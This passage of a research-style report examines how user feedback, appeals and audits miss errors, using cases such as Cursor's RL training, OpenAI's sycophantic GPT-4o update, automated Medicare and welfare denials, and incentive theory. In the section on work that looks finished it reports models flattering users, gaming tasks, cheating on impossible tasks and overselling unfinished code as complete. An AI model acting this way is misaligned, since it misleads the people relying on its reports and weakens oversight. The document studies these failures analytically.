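It can still be sensible not to penalize a model for doing nothing. Cursor had earlier trained Tab, a model that suggests the next change while a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by showing nothing whenever *p* is below 25%.

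The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had the same number of opportunities, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. A programmer who sees no Tab suggestion just keeps typing, whereas one who asks Composer for a change and gets an unnecessary question still doesn't have the change.

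### What users can and can't catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that the hacking is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it is disputed whether the reward does capture what users want.

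Cursor's two examples only partly support the argument. Both faults were among the easiest for users to catch, because a programmer can see at once that a requested edit is missing. Yet users' reactions did not stop either behaviour. Cursor's software had discarded the cases with broken calls, and staff found the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate.

The argument is weak for faults that users don't see. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If half of all hidden errors take more than 90 days to surface, as in the earlier example, only about one in 3,000 surfaces in the first hour. Code with the 29 February fault would receive a good reward long before a contract exposed the fault.

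The company expects its agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user every few hours or less. It thinks feedback will become rarer but clearer, because people will judge a complete result rather than a single edit. Waiting for the complete result could help, as later feedback helped the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study, provided the user can tell whether the result is right. Several hours of an agent's work may be harder to check than one edit.

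### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

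OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it acknowledges that they can favour answers that agree with the user. Its early assessment is that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the problem came from the ratings.

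Before release, OpenAI ran a small A/B test in which people seemed to like the new version, based on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and no test measured it. OpenAI released the new version because of the favourable figures, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it, too, relied heavily on whether users approved.

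The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company had monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, so users probably helped expose a fault that the tests had missed, as one would expect from Cursor's argument. But flattery is easy to notice, and fewer people would have known that anything was wrong if the model had only become more willing to confirm users' factual mistakes.

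OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it announced that it would test for sycophancy, try out some updates with volunteers, and give more weight to expert testers' judgement. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B test results look good.

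That last commitment addresses the failure most directly, because it allows other evidence to override users' approval. Both posts appeared within days of the rollback, so they describe the company's plans but can't show whether those plans worked.

### Work that looks finished

Cursor and OpenAI described faults they had already found and dealt with, and both had an interest in appearing in control. Heavy users of AI models can report problems the companies haven't fixed, although one person's experience covers only a small range of work.

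In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that current models often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He suspects that their ability to make work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it. In this report's terms, the detection rate would be falling faster than the error rate. This is Greenblatt's impression, and he did not measure either rate.

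In one of his examples, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it replied that it hadn't.

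He calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of other goals. He tentatively suggests that training rewarded a mix of separate habits that impressed graders on tasks they couldn't check properly. He doesn't think the model is deliberately sabotaging work or pursuing a single hidden aim, and for many of his examples he isn't sure whether it was misbehaving or just not capable enough.

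The models usually reported a problem when Greenblatt asked about it directly, so asking may be an easy way to catch more errors. Asking worked less well when the answer had consequences. When he let the model stop only after it declared the task thoroughly complete, it sometimes did so falsely. AI reviewers also helped, though the first model's write-up sometimes misled them.

Greenblatt's use of these models is far from typical. He gives them very hard tasks, often ones that no program can grade, and lets them run for long periods without supervision. On some kinds of task he saw cheating well over half the time, but he doesn't know how widely that applies. He expects the problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software. His evidence comes mostly from Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work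 less.

He sees about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced, or at least stop being a main obstacle, within a year (by April 2027), and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear by then. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for current ones. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge, because commercial pressure mainly removes the faults that customers notice.

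Anthropic described a later model, Mythos Preview, as its best aligned on almost every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt had not used the model and guessed from the published documents that the improvement was modest. One reason was that a company naturally improves its results on the measures it has, which may not cover work like his. Another was that the model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, about as often as earlier models did.

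An AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" commented on Greenblatt's LessWrong post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The commenter praised the post and objected to its overall mood rather than to any particular claim, and Greenblatt agreed with much of the comment. By July, the business press was also covering the complaint. Nolan (2026) reported in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that some agents appeared to be lying about their work, although a news report can't establish how common this is.

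Experiments offer better evidence about the cause. *Why do models task game?* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. This fits Greenblatt's view that weak checking encourages gaming tasks, but it also suggests that the behaviour responds to circumstances more than a crude habit would.

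Greenblatt expects more companies to train on live use, as Cursor does, partly to fix these problems. Training on real work could make models put more effort into it. But he warns that it could also train them to optimize for real-world results, such as whether anyone catches a hack, which would make the remaining hacks harder to find.

### Rework that no system records

When an agent leaves a job half done, somebody may finish it without telling anyone. Surveys can detect this rework because the people who did it can report it. Two widely quoted surveys suggest there is a lot of it, but both come from companies that sell a remedy.

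BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025 about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and 53% admitted sending it at least sometimes. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received and that each incident took up 1 hour and 56 minutes of their time.

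BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company with 10,000 staff, 40% of them affected, that comes to about $9 million a year. Another BetterUp page, *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, gives 1,004 respondents and 1 hour and 51 minutes. Fortune (2025) described the survey as ongoing, which may explain the difference.

*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the survey question, whose wording matters more than these discrepancies. The question asked about work that respondents believed to be AI-generated and that "looks like it completes a task at work, but is actually unhelpful, low quality", or seemed to show too little effort. Respondents were therefore guessing where the work came from, and could have counted a dull memo written by a person.

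Collins objects that people also produced bad work before AI, so the time lost to workslop depends on what the same colleagues would have sent without AI. BetterUp's own page partly supports this. According to the page, dealing with workslop took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. Taken literally, this means that most of the 1 hour and 51 minutes would have been spent on the task anyway. Collins adds that the survey covered bad AI work but not good AI work, so it can't show whether AI wastes more time than it saves.

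Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff, money and AI agents, reported in a January press release that employees spend nearly 40% of the time they save with AI on rework. The figure comes from a survey that Hanover Research ran in November 2025 with 3,200 respondents who used AI at work or had personal exposure to it. Half were directors or above, and all worked at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue.

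The exact figure in Workday's *Beyond Productivity* is 37%. Respondents estimated how many hours a week they saved by using AI themselves, and how many they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output from other people. Workday took the midpoint of each estimated range, added up the hours and divided the second total by the first. By these estimates, respondents spent 37 hours dealing with other people's poor AI output for every 100 hours they saved by using AI.

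This is a reasonable rough measure for a whole workforce, but it doesn't mean people spend 37% of the time they save fixing what their own AI tools produce. The question about lost time left out that work, and respondents may or may not have subtracted it from the hours they said they saved. The press release also says the lost time includes verifying outputs from "one-size-fits-all AI tools", but the published method mentions neither verification nor a particular kind of tool. In the same release, a Workday executive contrasts such tools with the company's own product.

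BetterUp blames poor guidance and tired employees, and says that neither remedy it recommends "comes from a better AI tool". Workday blames generic tools and a lack of training. Each company sells a remedy for the causes it names, and neither used its survey to test the explanations against each other.

A different questionnaire could avoid some of these problems. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a survey in which 412 employees at one company could report that an AI tool had taken more time than it saved. A separate question covered time lost to colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI work that moved effort to the recipient, who had to verify claims, shorten the text or redo the task. One complained about colleagues who send AI-written documents with a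 note asking the reader to check them for accuracy.

The surveys are fair evidence that people do a lot of correcting that may never be recorded as rework. A company can't use them to calculate its detection rate, because they don't link corrections to any particular system's outputs and because much of what annoyed respondents was long or vague rather than wrong. They also leave out errors that recipients didn't notice.

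## Public records of automated decisions on health care and benefits

Researchers, auditors and courts with access to the original files can sometimes find errors that went unnoticed when a decision was made, and several have done so in health care and public benefits. Some of the systems they examined were simple formulas, not modern AI, but the people who ran them also relied on something easy to record, such as money spent or the absence of a reply. The reviews sometimes show how poorly these stand-ins matched the truth.

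### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients by risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a teaching hospital. The software was meant to find the patients who most needed help. Its developers had trained it to predict the future cost of each patient's care as a proxy for that need.

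The researchers had records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients, and compared each patient's score with signs of illness such as chronic conditions and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the cut-off for automatically qualifying for the programme, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the software gave them lower scores.

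SCAN Health Plan, an American insurer, notes in its slides on the study that the software predicted costs accurately. A team that checked the predictions against later bills would have found little wrong. Patients who had never heard of the programme were also unlikely to notice or complain that they hadn't been offered a place. The researchers found the gap because they had measures of patients' illness that did not depend on the size of their bills. Even these measures may understate the problem, since a doctor has to see a patient to diagnose a chronic condition.

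Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the bias by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill near the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer to test a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the measured disparity by 84%.

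This is unusually clear evidence of a faulty proxy, because changing the target made such a difference while the patients and the data stayed the same. The fault required no bad intent, and cost was an understandable choice for a programme that is also meant to save money. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data, but that still concerns only one product.

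### What appeals reveal about insurance denials

Patients are more likely to notice when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. In its private branch, Medicare Advantage, insurers receive a fixed amount for each member and must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers. They often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before treating the patient. An insurer should approve requests that meet Medicare's coverage rules and deny the others, but because its payment is fixed, it can make more money by denying care that it should cover.

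Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, at least in part. So out of every 1,000 denials, insurers overturned about 93 at least in part, and about 885 were never appealed.

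The appeal record doesn't show what share of denials were wrong, because 885 of them were never appealed. Even if every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong. An insurer therefore can't infer from the low appeal rate that its decisions are sound, nor can a critic infer from the high reversal rate that four denials in five are wrong.

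The share of denials that were wrong could be lower than 9.3%. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the original request lacked a document, so the first decision could have been reasonable. Doctors also probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would raise the reversal rate even if the denials were no worse.

Appeal rates vary widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while members of CVS Health appealed 19.9%. Kaiser may make better decisions, or its doctors may be less inclined to challenge an affiliated insurer.

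In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2022), which audits the US health department, drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials, including some that nobody had appealed. Fifteen of the largest insurers had issued them in the first week of June 2019. Three were ineligible. Experts in coverage rules reviewed the other 247, and doctors examined the medical records where the decision depended on medical need. The office counted a treatment as medically necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed that it was.

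| | Estimated number in the week | Share of denials (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible denials | 12,273 | 100% |
| Denials of requests that met coverage rules | 1,631 | 13.3% (8.9–19.3%) |
| Those that the insurer reversed within three months | 343 | 2.8% (1.4–5.7%) |

If denials that broke the coverage rules count as errors, about 13% of denials were wrong, far below the share of appeals that succeed. After three months, insurers had reversed only 343 of the 1,631 wrong denials, a detection rate of about 21%. This figure is rough because the intervals are wide, but few sources allow even a rough estimate of the detection rate for decisions in ordinary use.

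In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that somebody had appealed. Nobody had challenged most of the remaining errors, and some came to light only because the auditors asked for the file. After one such request, an insurer found that its system had chosen the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and refused a $108 payment. The same fault may have affected 163 other payment requests.

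The comparison also suggests that many reversals do not correct errors. In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 86,193 of about 1.5 million prior authorisation denials on appeal, or 5.7%, twice the share that the auditors found to be both wrong and reversed. Doctors may have won many of these appeals by supplying evidence that the first request lacked. But the periods differ, and the auditors' sample is so small that chance could explain much of the gap.

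The review did not test AI, so it can't show whether automated denials are better or worse than human ones. Many of the wrong denials came from insurers' own medical criteria, such as a rule that a patient must have an X-ray before an MRI. The auditors could not determine whether Medicare's managers would have considered all of these denials improper, because the official guidance was unclear. A clearer federal rule has applied since 2024, so the error rate may have changed.

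### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In a case that began in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage in breach of their insurance contracts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The program predicts how much care patients will need after they leave hospital.

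According to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*, the plaintiffs claim that more than 90% of the denials were overturned on appeal and use this figure as evidence of a high error rate. Their complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right and both refer to denials, successful appeals would identify errors in about 0.18% of all denials. The error rate among the 99.8% that were not appealed would still be unknown.

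According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If that is true, a match between predicted and actual stays would not be evidence that the predictions were right, because staff were working to produce that match. For example, ending a patient's coverage on day 17 would make a prediction of 17 days appear correct.

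Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that owns naviHealth, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, it calls the tool a guide to the care a patient may need and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but allowed those about breach of contract and good faith to continue. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more documents. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, shows the two sides still arguing over whether the company could add a defence. At that point the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent a wider class of patients, and the allegations about the algorithm remain unproven.

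### Paying for denials that stand

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for treatment directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. In six states, technology companies use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment. CMS wants to cut waste without withholding necessary care. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare spending on skin substitutes, one of the treatments in the pilot, rose by nearly 700% in two years.

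The companies in CMS's WISeR model earn a share of the spending they avert. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a denial can earn a payment if the request did not meet Medicare's criteria and no resubmission or appeal has overturned the decision. A wrong denial can also earn a payment if nobody checks or contests it.

Suppose a company receives $100 for each denial that stands, and patients or doctors get 21% of wrong denials reversed, as in the Inspector General's sample. Each wrong denial earns the company $79 on average, while approving the same request would earn it no share of savings. If auditors catch one wrong denial in twenty, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed $1,580 to outweigh the gain. The $100 and the audit rate are invented, and the calculation ignores the cost of handling repeated requests.

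As safeguards, CMS requires a clinician to review every denial and pays a company at most once per patient for each treatment, with the company bearing the cost of all resubmissions. The agency also audits decisions and reduces payments for inaccurate or late ones. The audits matter most here because they can find wrong denials that nobody challenged. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that CMS will also penalise high appeal rates. A company could lower its appeal rate by making better decisions or by making appeals harder.

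HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises the first results, from a research letter in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June 2026, epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other treatments fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not yet need approval, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

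Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Spending would fall if a company were paid only for denying wasteful treatment, but it would also fall if patients gave up on treatment they needed. The CBS report describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who travelled ten hours in total to get one injection, then skipped another visit that he understood was only for paperwork. If someone like him goes without his next injection, the accounts will show a saving, but there will be no record of an appeal.

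CMS noticed some problems without waiting for appeals. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the group's account of an earlier batch of records, describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. The group opposes the way CMS runs the pilot, and complaints can't establish how many denials were wrong. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre responsible, says the aim is to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

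### Debts that people had to disprove

Appeals can at least show that someone objected. In two government programmes, officials treated a person's failure to object as a reason to believe the accusation.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, whose stated purpose was to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person had earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. When a total did not match the income a person had reported, the agency asked for an explanation. If the person did not respond or could not produce adequate records, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

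In an invented example, a woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claims benefits. Her annual income is $19,500, which averages $750 over 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system uses this average to calculate that she was overpaid $300 each fortnight. It bills her $3,900, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

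Many people who received such a demand could not find the old payslips they needed to disprove it. Some appealed, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that heard these cases ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency generally accepted these rulings instead of appealing to the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were published. It applied them only to the individuals concerned and kept using averaging for everyone else. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. The court's 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement put the total unlawfully claimed at about A$1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people.

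The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Besides using a faulty proxy, the scheme lacked the evidence of actual fortnightly income that the law required, and government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before it began. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who was supposed to check the scheme. Better measurement alone would not have stopped officials from ignoring or hiding what they already knew.

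The government had argued that recipients were responsible for reporting their income correctly, that the letters gave them a chance to do so, and that averaging was an established practice. Officials had used averaging before, but on a smaller scale and with more effort to obtain evidence from employers. Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the government adopted the scheme and later became prime minister, rejected the Commission's findings against him.

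Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system that went into service in October 2013 and looked for fraud by comparing benefit claims with employers' records. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. If the claimant didn't reply, the system could issue a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount.

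The agency was supposed to look for people who had lied on purpose. Not answering a questionnaire is poor evidence of that, because many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people stopped checking once they found work. Those who never saw the questionnaire could not point out the mistake, and some learned of it only when the state took their tax refunds or part of their wages. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them.

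That review followed lawsuits, press reports and criticism from the state's auditors. In a wider review, the agency reversed about 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff. Staff may have handled different cases, so the difference in reversal rates does not measure how much they helped, but errors clearly still occurred when they were involved.

MiDAS relied on a bad proxy for intent and on unreliable inferences about weekly pay, and claimants said they were denied their right to a fair hearing. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In court it argued that the claimants had sued too late, though a filing deadline is hard to meet for people who don't know they have been accused. In 2022 it agreed to settle a class action for $20 million.

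### How common such failures are

None of these cases shows how often automated decisions go wrong elsewhere. Courts and inquiries investigate systems that have already attracted suspicion, so it would be a mistake to apply Michigan's 93% to another state's software. Systems that work well are rarely investigated, which makes errors look more common than they are. But systems whose victims never find out also escape investigation, as with the silent failures that Bajaj could not count, and this makes errors look less common. The records don't show which bias is larger.

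The Inspector General's review avoids this problem because the auditors chose denials at random, whether or not anyone had complained. Its estimate covers 15 insurers in one week of 2019, but not other insurers or AI tools that came into use later. CMS could produce such figures more often. It already examines samples of denials in its regular audits of insurers, but the HHS Office of Inspector General noted in 2022 that CMS did not use them to calculate a rate of inappropriate denials.

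## Using several measures

The Inspector General's auditors opened the files themselves and so found wrong denials that nobody had appealed. Such reviews take experts and time, so organisations often add more figures instead, such as complaints and user ratings alongside rework. An extra figure can cover work that the existing one leaves out, or correct mistakes in it, but not if both figures miss the same errors.

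### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay for a job when only some parts of it can be measured. One of their examples is the American debate about paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the test.

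In a simple version of the model, a vendor's staff check the AI system's entries before delivery to the contract firm, spending *t*₁ hours on deadlines and *t*₂ hours on account numbers. The firm can't measure the work on deadlines, but it can roughly measure the work on account numbers from bounced payments, as *x* = *t*₂ + noise. It pays a fixed fee plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of *x*. The staff care only about their total hours and are content to work ten hours a day without a bonus.

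If *α* is zero, the staff don't mind how they divide the ten hours, so the firm can ask for six on deadlines and four on account numbers. If *α* is slightly above zero, every hour they move from deadlines to account numbers earns them more for the same effort, so they spend all ten on account numbers and may work a little longer as well. If a database with unchecked deadlines is worthless to the firm, the firm should pay only the fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail.

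The result is this extreme because an hour on one task fully replaces an hour on the other. More generally, the best bonus depends on *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured work, *C*₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of more work on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how much work on the unmeasured task raises the cost of doing more of it. With *B*₁ = 10 and *B*₂ = 20, the expression is 4 if *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.3. If reading a contract for its account number also makes the deadline easier to find, the ratio might be −0.3. The expression then rises to 16, and a strong reward for the measured task helps the unmeasured one too.

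Now suppose the firm finds a way to measure the work on deadlines as well. When the tasks compete fully, the two bonuses have to be equal, or the staff will put all their hours into the better-paid task. If the measures' errors are independent, the model gives a best common bonus of

*α* = *B*′ / (1 + *rc*(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where *B*′ is the value of another hour of work, *r* is the staff's dislike of uncertain pay, *c* is how fast the cost of working longer rises, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the variances of the measures' errors. If *rc* and *σ*₁² are both 1, the best bonus is a third of *B*′ when the new measure is as precise as the old one, but only a tenth when its variance is eight times as large. So a poor measure of deadlines is a reason to weaken the reward for account numbers too.

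The economic model describes people, and an AI system earns no wages. The closest equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave an AI system as it is instead of training it further on the rework count. That makes sense if the system already does decent work, as the staff in the example do when they work ten hours without a bonus. The argument also holds only if the tasks compete for a limited resource, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

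Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The contract firm could train one system on bounced payments and use it only for account numbers. A separate system, never trained on rework, would handle deadlines. Improving the scores on account numbers could then no longer make the work on deadlines worse.

### The error that averaging leaves in place

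Often a firm has several measures of the same goal. Suppose each measure *Mᵢ* is the goal *G* plus a bias *B* that all of them share, plus its own noise:

*Mᵢ* = *G* + *B* + noise*ᵢ*

The average of *n* measures is *G* + *B* plus the average of the noise. If the noise terms are independent and each has variance *σ*², their average has variance *σ*²/*n*, but *B* stays the same. For example, if the noise and the bias each have a standard deviation of three percentage points, one measure is typically off by 4.2 points. An average of three is off by 3.5, and an average of a thousand is still off by 3.

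Rework rates, complaint rates and user ratings share a large bias of this kind. A customer who doesn't know that the cancellation deadline is wrong won't send the entry back, complain about it or give it a bad rating.

Suppose a system makes 100 errors and people notice 40 of them. Each noticed error has a 60% chance of appearing in the rework record, a 50% chance of leading to a complaint and a 40% chance of leading to a bad rating, all independently. The rework record alone contains 24 errors. All three records together contain about 35, since a noticed error is missing from all three only 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). The two extra records are worth adding, but more records that depend on people noticing errors could not bring the total above 40. Adding an automatic check that finds half of all errors, whether or not people notice them, would raise the total from 35 to about 68.

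The three records can agree because they share a bias, so agreement alone doesn't show that they track the quality of the work. If quality *G* and shared bias *B* are independent, the correlation between any two measures is (Var(*G*) + Var(*B*)) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*B*) + *σ*²), so variance in *B* raises it exactly as much as variance in *G*. All three figures would improve together if the system made fewer errors, and also if its errors became harder to notice.

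Adding a measure of patients' health did help with the hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost. The health measure was also imperfect, but it did not depend on how much anyone had spent on the patients.

### Sums, floors and unrewarded figures

In a weighted sum, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another, at a rate set by the weights. If a support system's score is half its pass rate and half its user rating, both out of 100, a friendlier tone that adds ten rating points more than makes up for a nine-point fall in the pass rate. Training will favour whichever part of the score is easiest to raise, even if the weights correctly reflect the firm's priorities.

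Setting a minimum for one measure prevents a firm from trading it away for gains on another. The firm might train for a high user rating but reject any version with a pass rate below 95%. The pass rate will then tend to settle just above 95%, because nothing rewards raising it further. A version can also meet the minimum because its errors are less noticeable, and a vendor can meet it by changing which items count.

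The firm can also watch a figure without using it to train, pay for or select anything. Nobody then gains by distorting the figure, as was the case with Campbell's census. By watching Composer's editing rate, Cursor's staff noticed that the model was asking too many questions. But training on one figure can distort another that nobody rewards. If a more confident tone reduces complaints, it will probably also raise user ratings, which will then seem to confirm the improvement.

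A measure that is only monitored is useless if nobody ever acts on it. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. But a manager who rejects twenty versions until the measure looks right has started selecting versions by that measure. The best compromise is probably to investigate when the measure looks wrong, then accept or reject the version based on the findings.

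### Tests with several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested similar rules on reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with an ensemble of five reward models, which learned from the same data but started from different random settings. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

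They combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The penalty was the variance of the scores multiplied by a constant, and a constant of 0.5 worked best in one set of tests. Here are three invented answers with invented scores.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
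| Good answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean gives a higher score to the answer that one model overrates than to the good answer. The other two rules correct this, but none of the three helps with the last answer.

Coste and colleagues used several reward models to select the best of up to 12,500 answers. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, selecting by the mean score still led to over-optimisation, but the two more cautious rules for combining scores did not. All three rules led to better final answers than single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the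 original model. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

This was a favourable test for ensembles because the wrong labels were random, so there was no systematic mistake for all five models to learn. Feedback from customers who can't see a certain kind of error does contain a systematic mistake.

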